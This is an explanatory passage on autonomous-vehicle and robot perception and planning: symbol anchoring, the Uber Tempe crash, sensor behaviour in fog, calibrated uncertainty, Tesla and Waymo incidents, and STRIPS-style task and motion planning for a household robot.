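The calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the one before, but real detectors' misses are correlated. Successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever hid the van in one frame, such as glare or an unusual paint job, probably hides it in the next. In an extreme case, a detector could find four of five vans in every frame and never find the fifth. Its hit rate would still be 80%, but the software would confirm four vans after three frames and drive into the fifth. Requiring more hits in a row would delay confirmation of the four without helping to detect the fifth.

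### Keeping a symbol attached to the same object

To keep avoiding the van after it leaves the forward camera's view, the software needs a record of the van that outlasts the detections. Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti called the general problem anchoring, which they defined in 2003 as creating the connection between a symbol and the sensor data for the same physical object, and maintaining it over time. Anchoring is the part of the symbol grounding problem that deals with particular objects, such as "the van ahead".

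*Sensor-to-Symbol Reasoning for Embedded Intelligence* (Kortenkamp, Beeson and Cassimatis, 2010) uses an apple to illustrate when a system should create a new symbol for an object. If something briefly hides the apple, the system should keep using the same symbol when the apple reappears. If an apple appears somewhere else at about the same time, the system needs a second symbol, because one apple cannot be in two places at once.

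In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) named three basic operations for connecting a symbol to an object. "Find" makes the connection for the first time, "track" keeps it up to date, and "reacquire" restores it after the object has been out of sight. The record of the connection is called an anchor. According to Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, it holds the symbol, the latest group of measurements from the object and the best current estimate of its properties. A separate relation connects words to measurable values, for example "green" to a range of colour values.

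In one example, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrols a corridor, looking for garbage cans. It detects two cans, creates an anchor for each, then drives up to them and records how they smell. On a later pass, the camera produces a new set of measurements, labelled Gar-27, which the software attaches to the existing anchor Gar-1. That anchor still holds the can's recorded smell, even though the camera can't detect smells.

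Someone later removes a third can from the corridor. The can's anchor has a "life" value that falls each time the robot fails to detect the can where it expects to. When the value reaches zero, the software deletes the anchor. Coradeschi and Loutfi regard this as a simple stopgap, since it is unclear in principle when a system should delete an object's anchor. If the car deleted the van's anchor after half a second without a detection, it could lose track of the van after 5 m and steer back into its side. If it never deleted anchors, it would keep avoiding vans that had driven away. Lowering the life value only when the sensors should have detected the object helps prevent premature deletion, because a forward camera can't be expected to detect a van beside the car.

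A description can also fit more than one object, or fit an object only partly because some of its properties are out of view. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues treated such failures as planning problems, in which the robot chooses actions to get better sensor data. They tested the method on a mobile robot with a colour camera.

Recent robot systems still use a similar record. When an object disappears behind another, *ECoMEM* (2026), a memory design for robot control, keeps the object's identity and the last location for which it had evidence. In *Robo-Harness K1*, each anchor has a flag that shows whether its current measurement is valid. If tracking becomes uncertain, the software marks the measurement as invalid but keeps the old reference. Distinguishing current measurements from old ones matters on a road, where the last known position is a good guide to where a parked van is now but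 not to where a cyclist is.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph) with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

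The radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s², this system's limit, stops in about 29 m, so the detection came early enough and the failure occurred in the later steps.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the software predicted paths. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and a likely goal based on its class. If the software classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle, it normally assigned the goal of moving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. If an object's class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and predicted the path as if the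 object were new.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
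| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software stopped using them each time it reclassified her. When her class stayed the same long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal it had assigned her to predict that she would move along the lane instead of across it. It could have predicted a crossing from her observed speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The software had no goal to assign to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking.

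At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 s that plan no longer worked, and the car was about 22 m away, too close to stop within its braking limits. The software then held back any emergency response for 1 s, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After that second it still could not avoid the crash, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

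The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, so the perception failure was one of several causes. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

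After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 m and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. Because the new version also classified her correctly, the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

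Anchoring research had already described the right behaviour. Coradeschi and Loutfi say that the link between a symbol and its object should stay intact while the object's properties change. Class is one of those properties, so a system that revises an object's class has learned something about the object and has no reason to discard its record of the object's past positions.

### Choosing what the software can represent

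Fixed classes failed badly in Tempe, but they are useful because software that has classified something as a van can look up a typical length, a top speed and the traffic rules that apply. It can also easily compute relations such as "behind" or "next to" between objects that have names and positions. *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a robot that stores each recognised object as a simple 3D shape in a spatial database and uses the database to compute such relations, even as its viewpoint changes. However, the database has no entry for an object the robot hasn't detected. A fixed list of classes also forces a fallen tree or a person pushing a bicycle into the nearest class or into "other".

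An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid, without assigning it a class. An area 40 m long and 10 m wide has 10,000 cells if each cell is 0.2 m across. Suppose a lidar reading is four times as likely when a cell is full as when it is empty. If the cell starts at even odds, two such readings with independent errors raise the odds to 16 to 1, a 94% probability that it is full.

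The gap predicate works well on a grid, because the gap is the distance from the car's body to the nearest full cell, whether that cell contains a van, a tree or an unfamiliar piece of farm machinery. The cells limit precision, though, since the required 0.5 m gap is only two and a half cells wide. A basic grid also cannot represent "past the van", because it doesn't record which cells belong to the van, and it doesn't distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block. In Tempe, a grid would have marked the woman's position however the system classified her, but without a speed for each cell it would have shown the car's lane as free until she stepped into it.

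An open-vocabulary detector accepts any phrase as the class to look for. A vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, converts the phrase and each region of the image into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The system can therefore search for "the van with its back doors open" without anyone training a detector for such vans. *ECoMEM* uses one such detector, OWLv2, to find objects named in the robot's instruction. In *Robo-Harness K1*, a segmentation model called SAM 3 returns several candidate regions for a text query, and an AI agent looks at the outlined regions and picks one.

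Such a system finds only the objects it is told to look for. In *AnchorVLN*, the perception software searches for a list of words, and that list determines which objects enter the robot's memory. The system therefore has one tool for adding words and another for checking whether an object is present. If "ladder" isn't on the list, a ladder lying in the road will be missing from the memory. The grid would still include it, which is a good reason to run both.

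Language models can also be poor at geometry. *AnchorVLN* reports that a model asked which candidate was closest to a reference object consistently returned the reference object itself. The system therefore makes such comparisons using ordinary arithmetic on stored positions. Similarly, a car can use the model to help identify the van, but the 0.5 m gap has to come from measured geometry.

All these approaches begin with what is in the scene, whereas George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), begin with skills they assume the robot already has, such as opening a cupboard door. Each skill has a set of states from which it works and a set of states in which it can end. A plan works if each skill ends in a state from which the next can start. The planner therefore needs only symbols that test whether a state is in one of these sets, and they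 prove that such symbols are enough to evaluate any plan made from the skills. Their robot learned its symbols for a manipulation task from point clouds, map locations and joint angles, and then planned with them.

For the car, one such symbol might mean "passing on the left will work from here". It would combine the open width, the car's speed and the oncoming traffic, and it would leave out the van's colour without anyone specifying that. The symbol need not match any human word, so a passenger might not be able to use it to give a directive. It also omits differences that don't affect the skills. If "success" only means getting past, a symbol might not distinguish a cardboard box from a dog. The robot also has to learn from failures which states are unsuitable, so a car would have to do much of this learning in simulation.

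### Knowing which facts matter

With any of these representations, the software can compute far more facts about a street than it can use. The van's colour doesn't matter, but its brake lights might, and so might a person standing beside its sliding door. It is hard to represent what is relevant to a situation without listing everything that isn't. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis calls this the framing problem and traces it to the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes.

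In Sifakis's architecture, the perception module uses stored knowledge to establish the context, then concentrates on what matters there. The difficulty then is finding the right knowledge, and he compares two methods for doing so. One stores knowledge as lists of numbers and retrieves whatever is most similar to the current input. It is fast and handles messy data, but provides no justification for why an item was retrieved. The other stores facts as a graph of linked entities, which supports precise queries and logical inference but becomes slow as the graph grows. Writing a precise query also requires knowing in advance what matters, which was the original problem. Sifakis thinks that combining the two methods adds complexity without removing the conflict between them, and he considers the problem unresolved.

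*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) proposes that information is relevant if the system needs it to pursue its goals as well as it possibly can. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down if people want to cross, regardless of how many there are or what colour their shirts are. If the car also aims to save time, the number of people becomes relevant, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker.

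To apply this definition, a designer models the car and its surroundings as a game and computes the car's best strategy. The designer then removes observations and pieces of knowledge, checking each time whether the car can still do equally well. When nothing more can be removed without making the car do worse, the remaining set is a relevant combination. There can be several such combinations. For example, a car might learn the lane's width from either its map or its camera, and need only one of them. The method can therefore help a designer decide whether to spend money on a better sensor or a better map.

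Rakow intends the analysis for early design, with simple, abstract models, and leaves the unknown parts of the real world to future work. The analysis is also seriously limited by its inputs, which are a model of the world and a list of everything the system might hold beliefs about. It can remove facts from the list but cannot add one that nobody included. If people in the model cross only at crosswalks and everything else keeps to its lane, an object's class and current position might be enough to predict its path. The analysis could then label as irrelevant the tracking history that the software in Tempe needed.

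## Keeping perception reliable when conditions change

Engineers train perception software on recordings, which never cover everything a car will meet. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions in those recordings and the conditions the car faces. It comes in three forms. Weather, dirt or a knock can corrupt the sensor readings. Accurate readings can show a scene or object missing from the training data. Familiar readings can also take on a new meaning, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

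A better sensor helps with fog but not with the police officer. In *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pinto (2023) draws a related distinction between uncertainty inherent in a measurement, which no design can remove, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce only the second kind.

### How weather, dirt and knocks damage the readings

Fog droplets scatter light, so a camera records less contrast between the van and the road. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast. Contrast falls exponentially, so at distance d in fog with visibility V, the fraction left is roughly:

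e^(−3d/V)

With a visibility of 50 m, the van keeps 22% of its contrast at 25 m and 9% at 40 m. A detector that needs 20% of the original contrast would lose the van beyond 27 m.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, out and back, so its signal falls faster. In the same fog, the echo from the van has about 5% of its clear-air strength at 25 m and less than 1% at 40 m. The droplets also send back echoes, which can look like a solid object a few metres ahead. Radar waves pass through fog almost unaffected because they are far longer than a droplet is wide, but a typical car radar measures direction coarsely. At 25 m, a 1° error shifts an object's measured position by 0.44 m, nearly the whole 0.5 m gap.

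| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Low contrast | Weak echoes, false echoes from droplets | Little effect |
| Low sun | Pixels at their maximum value | Some extra noise | No effect |
| Dirt on the sensor | The same patch missing from every frame | The same directions missing from every scan | Weaker echoes under thick mud or wet snow |
| A knock that turns the sensor | Objects appear in the wrong direction | Points appear in the wrong place | Objects appear in the wrong direction |

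When glare from the sun drives pixels to their maximum value, the white van and the bright sky behind it look identical in the data, and no later software can separate them. Loss of calibration is harder to notice because each frame still looks normal. If a knock turns the camera, the van appears to have moved sideways, as it does with a heading error.

### Good readings that mislead

A van lying on its side gives the camera and lidar clean data, but a detector trained on upright vans may miss it. The same can happen with an unfamiliar kind of trailer or on a street in another country.

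Even perfect detection isn't enough when the meaning of a signal changes. A green light normally means the car may go, but not when an officer in the junction is holding up a hand. A dark traffic light may mean the power is out, in which case the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop. More labelled pictures of green lights won't help with the officer, because the detector already recognises the light correctly. The software also has to represent which signals override others.

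### The van in fog

If fog reduces the detector's hit rate from 80% to 50%, the expected wait for three hits in a row is the 14 frames calculated earlier, or 1.4 s. A van first visible at 25 m would be about 11 m away after that wait, well short of the 17.1 m safe distance.

The average understates the danger because the software sometimes fails to confirm the van before the car reaches it, 25 frames later. This happens on about 14% of approaches with a 50% hit rate and about 0.02% with an 80% hit rate. Both figures assume independent misses, but a dense patch of fog would make long runs of misses more likely.

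If the designer requires only two hits in a row, the expected wait drops to 6 frames, which leaves 19 m, enough to stop. But suppose the detector also reports a van that isn't there in 2% of frames, again independently. Requiring three hits in a row lets through one false van about every three and a half hours. Requiring two lets through about 14 an hour, and braking for them endangers the traffic behind the car.

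### Artificial damage and real weather

The early robustness tests artificially corrupted existing images, so researchers could compare the same scene with and without fog. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog, at five strengths. Detection performance fell to between 30% and 60% of its original level.

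Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 3D detection in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They tested 24 detectors against 27 kinds of corruption in camera and lidar data. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras with lidar were more robust. The most harmful corruptions involved motion, such as errors in correcting a lidar scan for the car's own movement, which tests limited to weather would have missed.

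Artificial fog often leaves out features of real fog, which comes in patches, wets the road, glows around headlights and changes how other drivers behave. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to artificial damage often carried over little or not at all to natural changes in the images. They tested classifiers on photographs, so the result doesn't measure how detectors on cars would perform, but it is a good reason to distrust an improvement shown only on artificial fog.

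More recently, *L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined lidar with a radar that also measures height. In simulated fog, this improved the standard detection score by up to 20% over lidar alone. The combination also did better on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in real rain, fog and snow. However, a higher average score doesn't show how many frames in a row a detector will miss one particular van.

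### More varied training data

The most direct remedy is to train the network on the conditions that cause trouble. Engineers can record in fog, add artificial fog to clear recordings, or simulate whole scenes. The network then has to rely on features that remain useful in fog, such as the van's outline, because others, such as sharp paint edges, no longer predict the answer.

Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in random artistic styles and found that detectors became substantially more robust to image corruption. For natural changes, Taori and colleagues found that larger and more diverse training sets were the main thing that helped, but a large performance gap remained.

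Collecting data on rare conditions takes a lot of driving. If dense fog makes up one hour in a thousand, 10,000 hours of ordinary driving contain ten hours of it, and few of those include a van parked in the lane. Simulation can generate more scenes with a parked van in fog, but only in the kinds of fog its programmers know how to model.

### Combining sensors that fail differently

Sensor fusion helps in bad weather if the sensors don't all fail together. A second camera protects a car against a broken camera but not against fog, which affects both. Pinto describes the same principle in aviation, where the Boeing 777's primary control system uses different processors, programming languages and compilers to avoid a shared failure.

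The software also has to determine which sensor is reliable. Weights based on the clear-air errors used earlier are four-fifths for the lidar and one-fifth for the radar. Suppose the van is 25 m away and the radar measures this correctly, but the lidar detects fog droplets at 12 m. The weighted average is 14.6 m, where there is neither a van nor a dense patch of droplets.

In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) built a network that varies each sensor's influence according to how much information its measurements contain. They trained it on clear-weather data and tested it on recordings from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, where it handled fog and snow that its training data did not include.

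Signs, bridges and manhole covers produce strong stationary radar echoes, as a parked van does, so designers often make the software discount stationary objects to prevent false braking. In fog, the car may therefore depend on radar even though its software gives radar the least weight of any sensor for detecting stationary objects.

### Adapting during use

A network can also adjust itself while the car drives. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages measured during training. Fog shifts those averages, but the software can recompute them from recent frames. Some methods also change the network's parameters to make its outputs more confident.

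No human labels the new frames, so the system cannot check whether adaptation is improving the network's predictions. If fog makes the network lean towards predicting "empty road", a method that rewards confidence can make that prediction more confident even if it is wrong. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that such methods can fail or do harm when several kinds of change occur together, when only a few inputs are available at a time, or when some classes are much more common than others. All three conditions are normal in driving. Adaptation also changes the network after its engineers have tested it, which is a serious objection when lives depend on the network.

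### Uncertainty with a guarantee

When fog makes perception worse, the software should at least widen its error estimates to match. Those estimates are calibrated if the actual errors are as large and as frequent as estimated. Conformal prediction can produce calibrated estimates without assuming a normal distribution or knowing how the network works.

Suppose engineers record 19 passes of parked vans and measure the true gap each time. For each pass, they calculate how much the software overstated the gap, counting an understatement as a negative number. They sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest and find that the 18th is 0.08 m.

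If the next pass is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when ranked by size with the other 19. In 18 of those positions, it is no larger than the 18th error. So the chance that the software overstates the next gap by at most 0.08 m is at least 18 in 20, or 90%. The software must predict a gap of at least 0.58 m to give the car this assurance that the true gap is at least 0.5 m, and 0.58 m just fits within the 0.6 m of total clearance.

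Stronger guarantees require more data. With 19 passes, the highest possible guarantee is 95%, using the largest error. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 passes. Sifakis puts the tolerable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible to achieve with present AI components. Guaranteeing at most one failure in 100 million passes would require about 100 million recorded passes, though a failure rate per pass isn't the same as one per hour.

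The guarantee's only assumption is that the next pass is like the earlier ones, and distribution shift violates it. If the engineers recorded all 19 passes in clear air, the guarantee for the 0.08 m doesn't apply in fog. Including some foggy passes only partly solves this, because the 90% is an average. If one pass in ten takes place in fog, the software could be right every time in clear air and wrong every time in fog, and still reach 90%. The engineers can calibrate separately for fog if the software can tell when it is foggy.

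### Noticing unfamiliar input

The confidence score of an ordinary classifier does not reliably indicate whether an input is familiar. The network gives each class a raw score, and a standard formula called softmax turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 4 for "van", 1 for "car" and 1 for "truck" give 91% for "van". Scores of −6, −9 and −9 also give 91%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An object that matches none of the classes can therefore receive a confident label.

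Other methods compare an input's internal features with those of the training data, or train a second network to estimate how likely the input is. These methods can fail unexpectedly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained networks of the second kind on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The networks assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the training photographs.

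Even a good detector of unfamiliar input raises many false alarms, because most frames are ordinary. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every 10 s on average. Some unfamiliar inputs, such as a van painted with flowers, are harmless, while fog can be familiar and still hide what the car needs to detect. A car therefore also needs a direct check of how much its sensors can currently detect.

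### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, includes such a check. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the software has to warn the driver when its cameras no longer provide a good enough view. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the software gives this warning.

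NHTSA closed the preliminary stage of its investigation on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced a system to detect degraded camera performance. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

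Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know in March which cars had received the update. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", which it presents as a way to eliminate vision loss from glare.

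The nine crashes don't establish a crash rate because NHTSA's summary doesn't include how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, since gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes. There is stronger evidence about how the warnings failed. If the software warns the driver only when it has trouble with a particular vehicle, the driver has almost no time left to react. The van becomes visible in fog at 25 m, and at 10 m/s a driver who needs 1.5 s to react covers 15 m of that distance before responding. The system therefore has to detect the fog itself, before an obstacle appears.

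The case is now an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA asked for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall since then.

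### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A car can also handle an unusual scene by requesting help from a person, which works as long as few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote worker that it should proceed, and wait for the answer.

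Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars waited at junctions for replies. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

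A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose the cars reach 1,200 dark junctions an hour and ask for help at a quarter of them, and each request takes a worker one minute. Four workers can answer only 240 of the 300 requests an hour, so after one hour 60 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

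Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the filing doesn't show how many were due to dark traffic lights. SFCTA's figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo counted only 829 vehicles in the area. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage well.

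According to SFCTA, the few cars that did not move on in time delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so remote workers might have had to release them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately cannot work out that order.

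Waymo says its cars recognised most of the dark lights correctly. But dark lights had become more common, and every car met them at the same time. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and a way to mark a whole region as having no power, so that cars there need less confirmation. This makes sense because fifty dark lights have a common cause rather than fifty local faults. The filing gives no test results for either change. Waymo also told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rulemaking. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, seems to disagree. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, he asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

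### Limiting where and when the car drives

When none of these measures works well enough in some condition, the operator can keep the car out of it. A system's operational design domain states the roads, weather, speeds and times in which it is meant to work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires most companies applying for a deployment permit to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. If 1% of those 50,000 miles were in fog, the company would have 500 test miles in fog.

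The domain includes a speed limit, and a lower limit gives the software more time to confirm the van. With the 50% hit rate, the software needs 38 frames, or 3.8 s, to confirm the van on 95% of approaches. By the earlier safe-distance formula, the car can wait that long and still stop if it drives at no more than about 5 m/s (18 km/h). The operator has to decide whether such a slow taxi is worth running.

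The company also has to notice when conditions leave the domain, which may happen during a ride. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and tightened its weather limits. In November, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described cars stopped on flooded San Francisco streets, including one in the middle of a crosswalk. A car that stops in front of the water avoids the danger of driving into it but can block the street.

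The following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before forecast storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service early keeps cars from leaving their domain mid-ride, but it leaves riders without taxis. It also works only for events that can be forecast, which excludes a substation fire.

Regulators can shrink the domain too. On 17 November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo stopped using freeways in every state. It had already pulled its cars off freeways for a time after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). In August,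 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) had approved a passenger safety plan for a larger operating area. Freeways are easy to exclude from a map, but construction zones can still appear overnight on the remaining streets.

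## Breaking an instruction into steps a robot can carry out

A household robot told to "put the mug in the dishwasher" needs to take several actions, and the instruction names only the last one. The dishwasher may be closed, and a robot with one arm can't open it while holding the mug. The robot's software has to find the missing steps and put them in an order that works in that kitchen.

### Operators, preconditions and effects

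The classic way to describe a step comes from STRIPS, the planning program for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described the program before they had finished writing it. Each kind of step is an operator. It has a name, preconditions that must be true before the robot takes the step, and effects, which list the facts that the step makes true and those it makes false. Four operators are enough for the mug:

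| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | Robot is somewhere else | Robot is at that place and no longer at the old one |
| Open the dishwasher | Robot is at the dishwasher, hand is empty, door is closed | Door is open and no longer closed |
| Pick up an object | Robot is where the object is, hand is empty | Robot is holding the object; hand is no longer empty; object is no longer where it was |
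| Put an object down | Robot is at the chosen place and holding the object; for the dishwasher rack, door is open | Object is at that place; hand is empty |

At the start, the robot is at the table with an empty hand, the mug is on the counter and the dishwasher is closed. The goal is "mug in the rack". STRIPS compares the current state with the goal and looks for operators that reduce the difference. Only "put down" can get the mug into the rack, and it requires an open door and a mug in the hand. Opening the door requires an empty hand, so the robot should do that first. The plan has six steps:

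1. Go to the dishwasher.
2. Open it.
3. Go to the counter.
4. Pick up the mug.
5. Go to the dishwasher.
6. Put the mug in the rack.

The robot leaves the door open afterwards because the goal doesn't mention the door.

An earlier planning program by Cordell Green needed explicit statements about everything a step left unchanged, for example that a box stays where it is when the robot drives across the room. This difficulty is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided most of it by assuming that any fact an operator doesn't mention stays the same. This assumption saves much computation, but it gives wrong results when a step has side effects that the designer forgot. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a kitchen robot that picks up a plate with a pizza on it, which moves the pizza too. If the operator updated only the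 plate's position, the planner would still record the pizza as being on the table.

Nilsson and Fikes also distinguish an operator from its routine, the program that moves the robot. The planner works only with operators, and its only information about whether a routine will succeed is what the designer put in the preconditions.

### A correct plan that the arm cannot carry out

Now suppose the mug stands against the wall under a low shelf, with a plate propped upright in front of it. The shelf blocks the gripper from above, and the plate blocks it from the front. The robot is at the counter and its hand is empty, so every precondition of "pick up the mug" is still true. The six-step plan is therefore symbolically valid, but the robot cannot carry it out.

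If the designer added the precondition "nothing blocks the mug", software would have to plan the arm's movement to check it, because whether the plate blocks the mug depends on the shape of the gripper, the angle of the hand and where the robot stands. A robot could instead learn such conditions from its own skills, as in the work of Konidaris and colleagues, but it would need experience with similar clutter.

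*From semantics to execution* (Eppe, Nguyen and Wermter, 2019) divides the grounding of a step into two problems. The first is to turn the symbolic action into a numerical target, such as the coordinates where an object should end up. The second is to find a movement that reaches the target from the current position while avoiding obstacles. In the mug example, the target is definite (fingers around the mug), but the robot fails because no path leads there.

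### Searching over steps and motions together

Task and motion planning is a family of methods that choose the steps, the numbers and the movements together. Garrett and colleagues use the term "plan skeleton" for a sequence of steps whose numbers have not yet been chosen. For the mug, these include where the robot stands, how its fingers hold the mug, where in the rack the mug goes and which path the arm follows. The planner has to choose them all so that the grasp is stable, the arm can reach and nothing collides.

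These values depend on one another across steps. For example, a robot can lift a mug by gripping it near the rim, but mugs go into a dishwasher upside down, so once the robot turns the mug over, its fingers are between the mug and the rack. A bad grip chosen in step 4 doesn't cause a problem until step 6.

In the most direct method, a step planner proposes a skeleton and a second program tries to fill in the numbers. If that fails, the step planner proposes another skeleton. It does this much better if it also receives the reason for the failure. If it receives only the fact that the plan failed, it can rule out only that plan, and it might next propose the same steps with an unnecessary detour past the table. Garrett and colleagues describe planners that record a counterexample, meaning a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. Here the counterexample would be that the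 hand cannot reach the mug while the plate is where it is now, which rules out every plan that picks up the mug before moving the plate.

If the rest of the counter is full, the plate has to go on the table, and the new plan has ten steps:

1. Go to the dishwasher.
2. Open it.
3. Go to the counter.
4. Pick up the plate.
5. Go to the table.
6. Put the plate down.
7. Go to the counter.
8. Pick up the mug.
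9. Go to the dishwasher.
10. Put the mug in the rack.

Garrett and colleagues show a robot solving this kind of problem by moving a green block out of the way, then picking up a blue cup and pouring its contents into a bowl. In the mug example, putting the plate in the dishwasher too would take just as many steps and still meet the goal, even if the plate was clean.

Other planners start with the numbers, generating many grasps, positions and resting places and checking which ones fit together. They then search for steps that use only those, and generate more if they find no plan. This order makes sense when most skeletons would fail anyway. A third group checks after adding each step whether some set of numbers still works.

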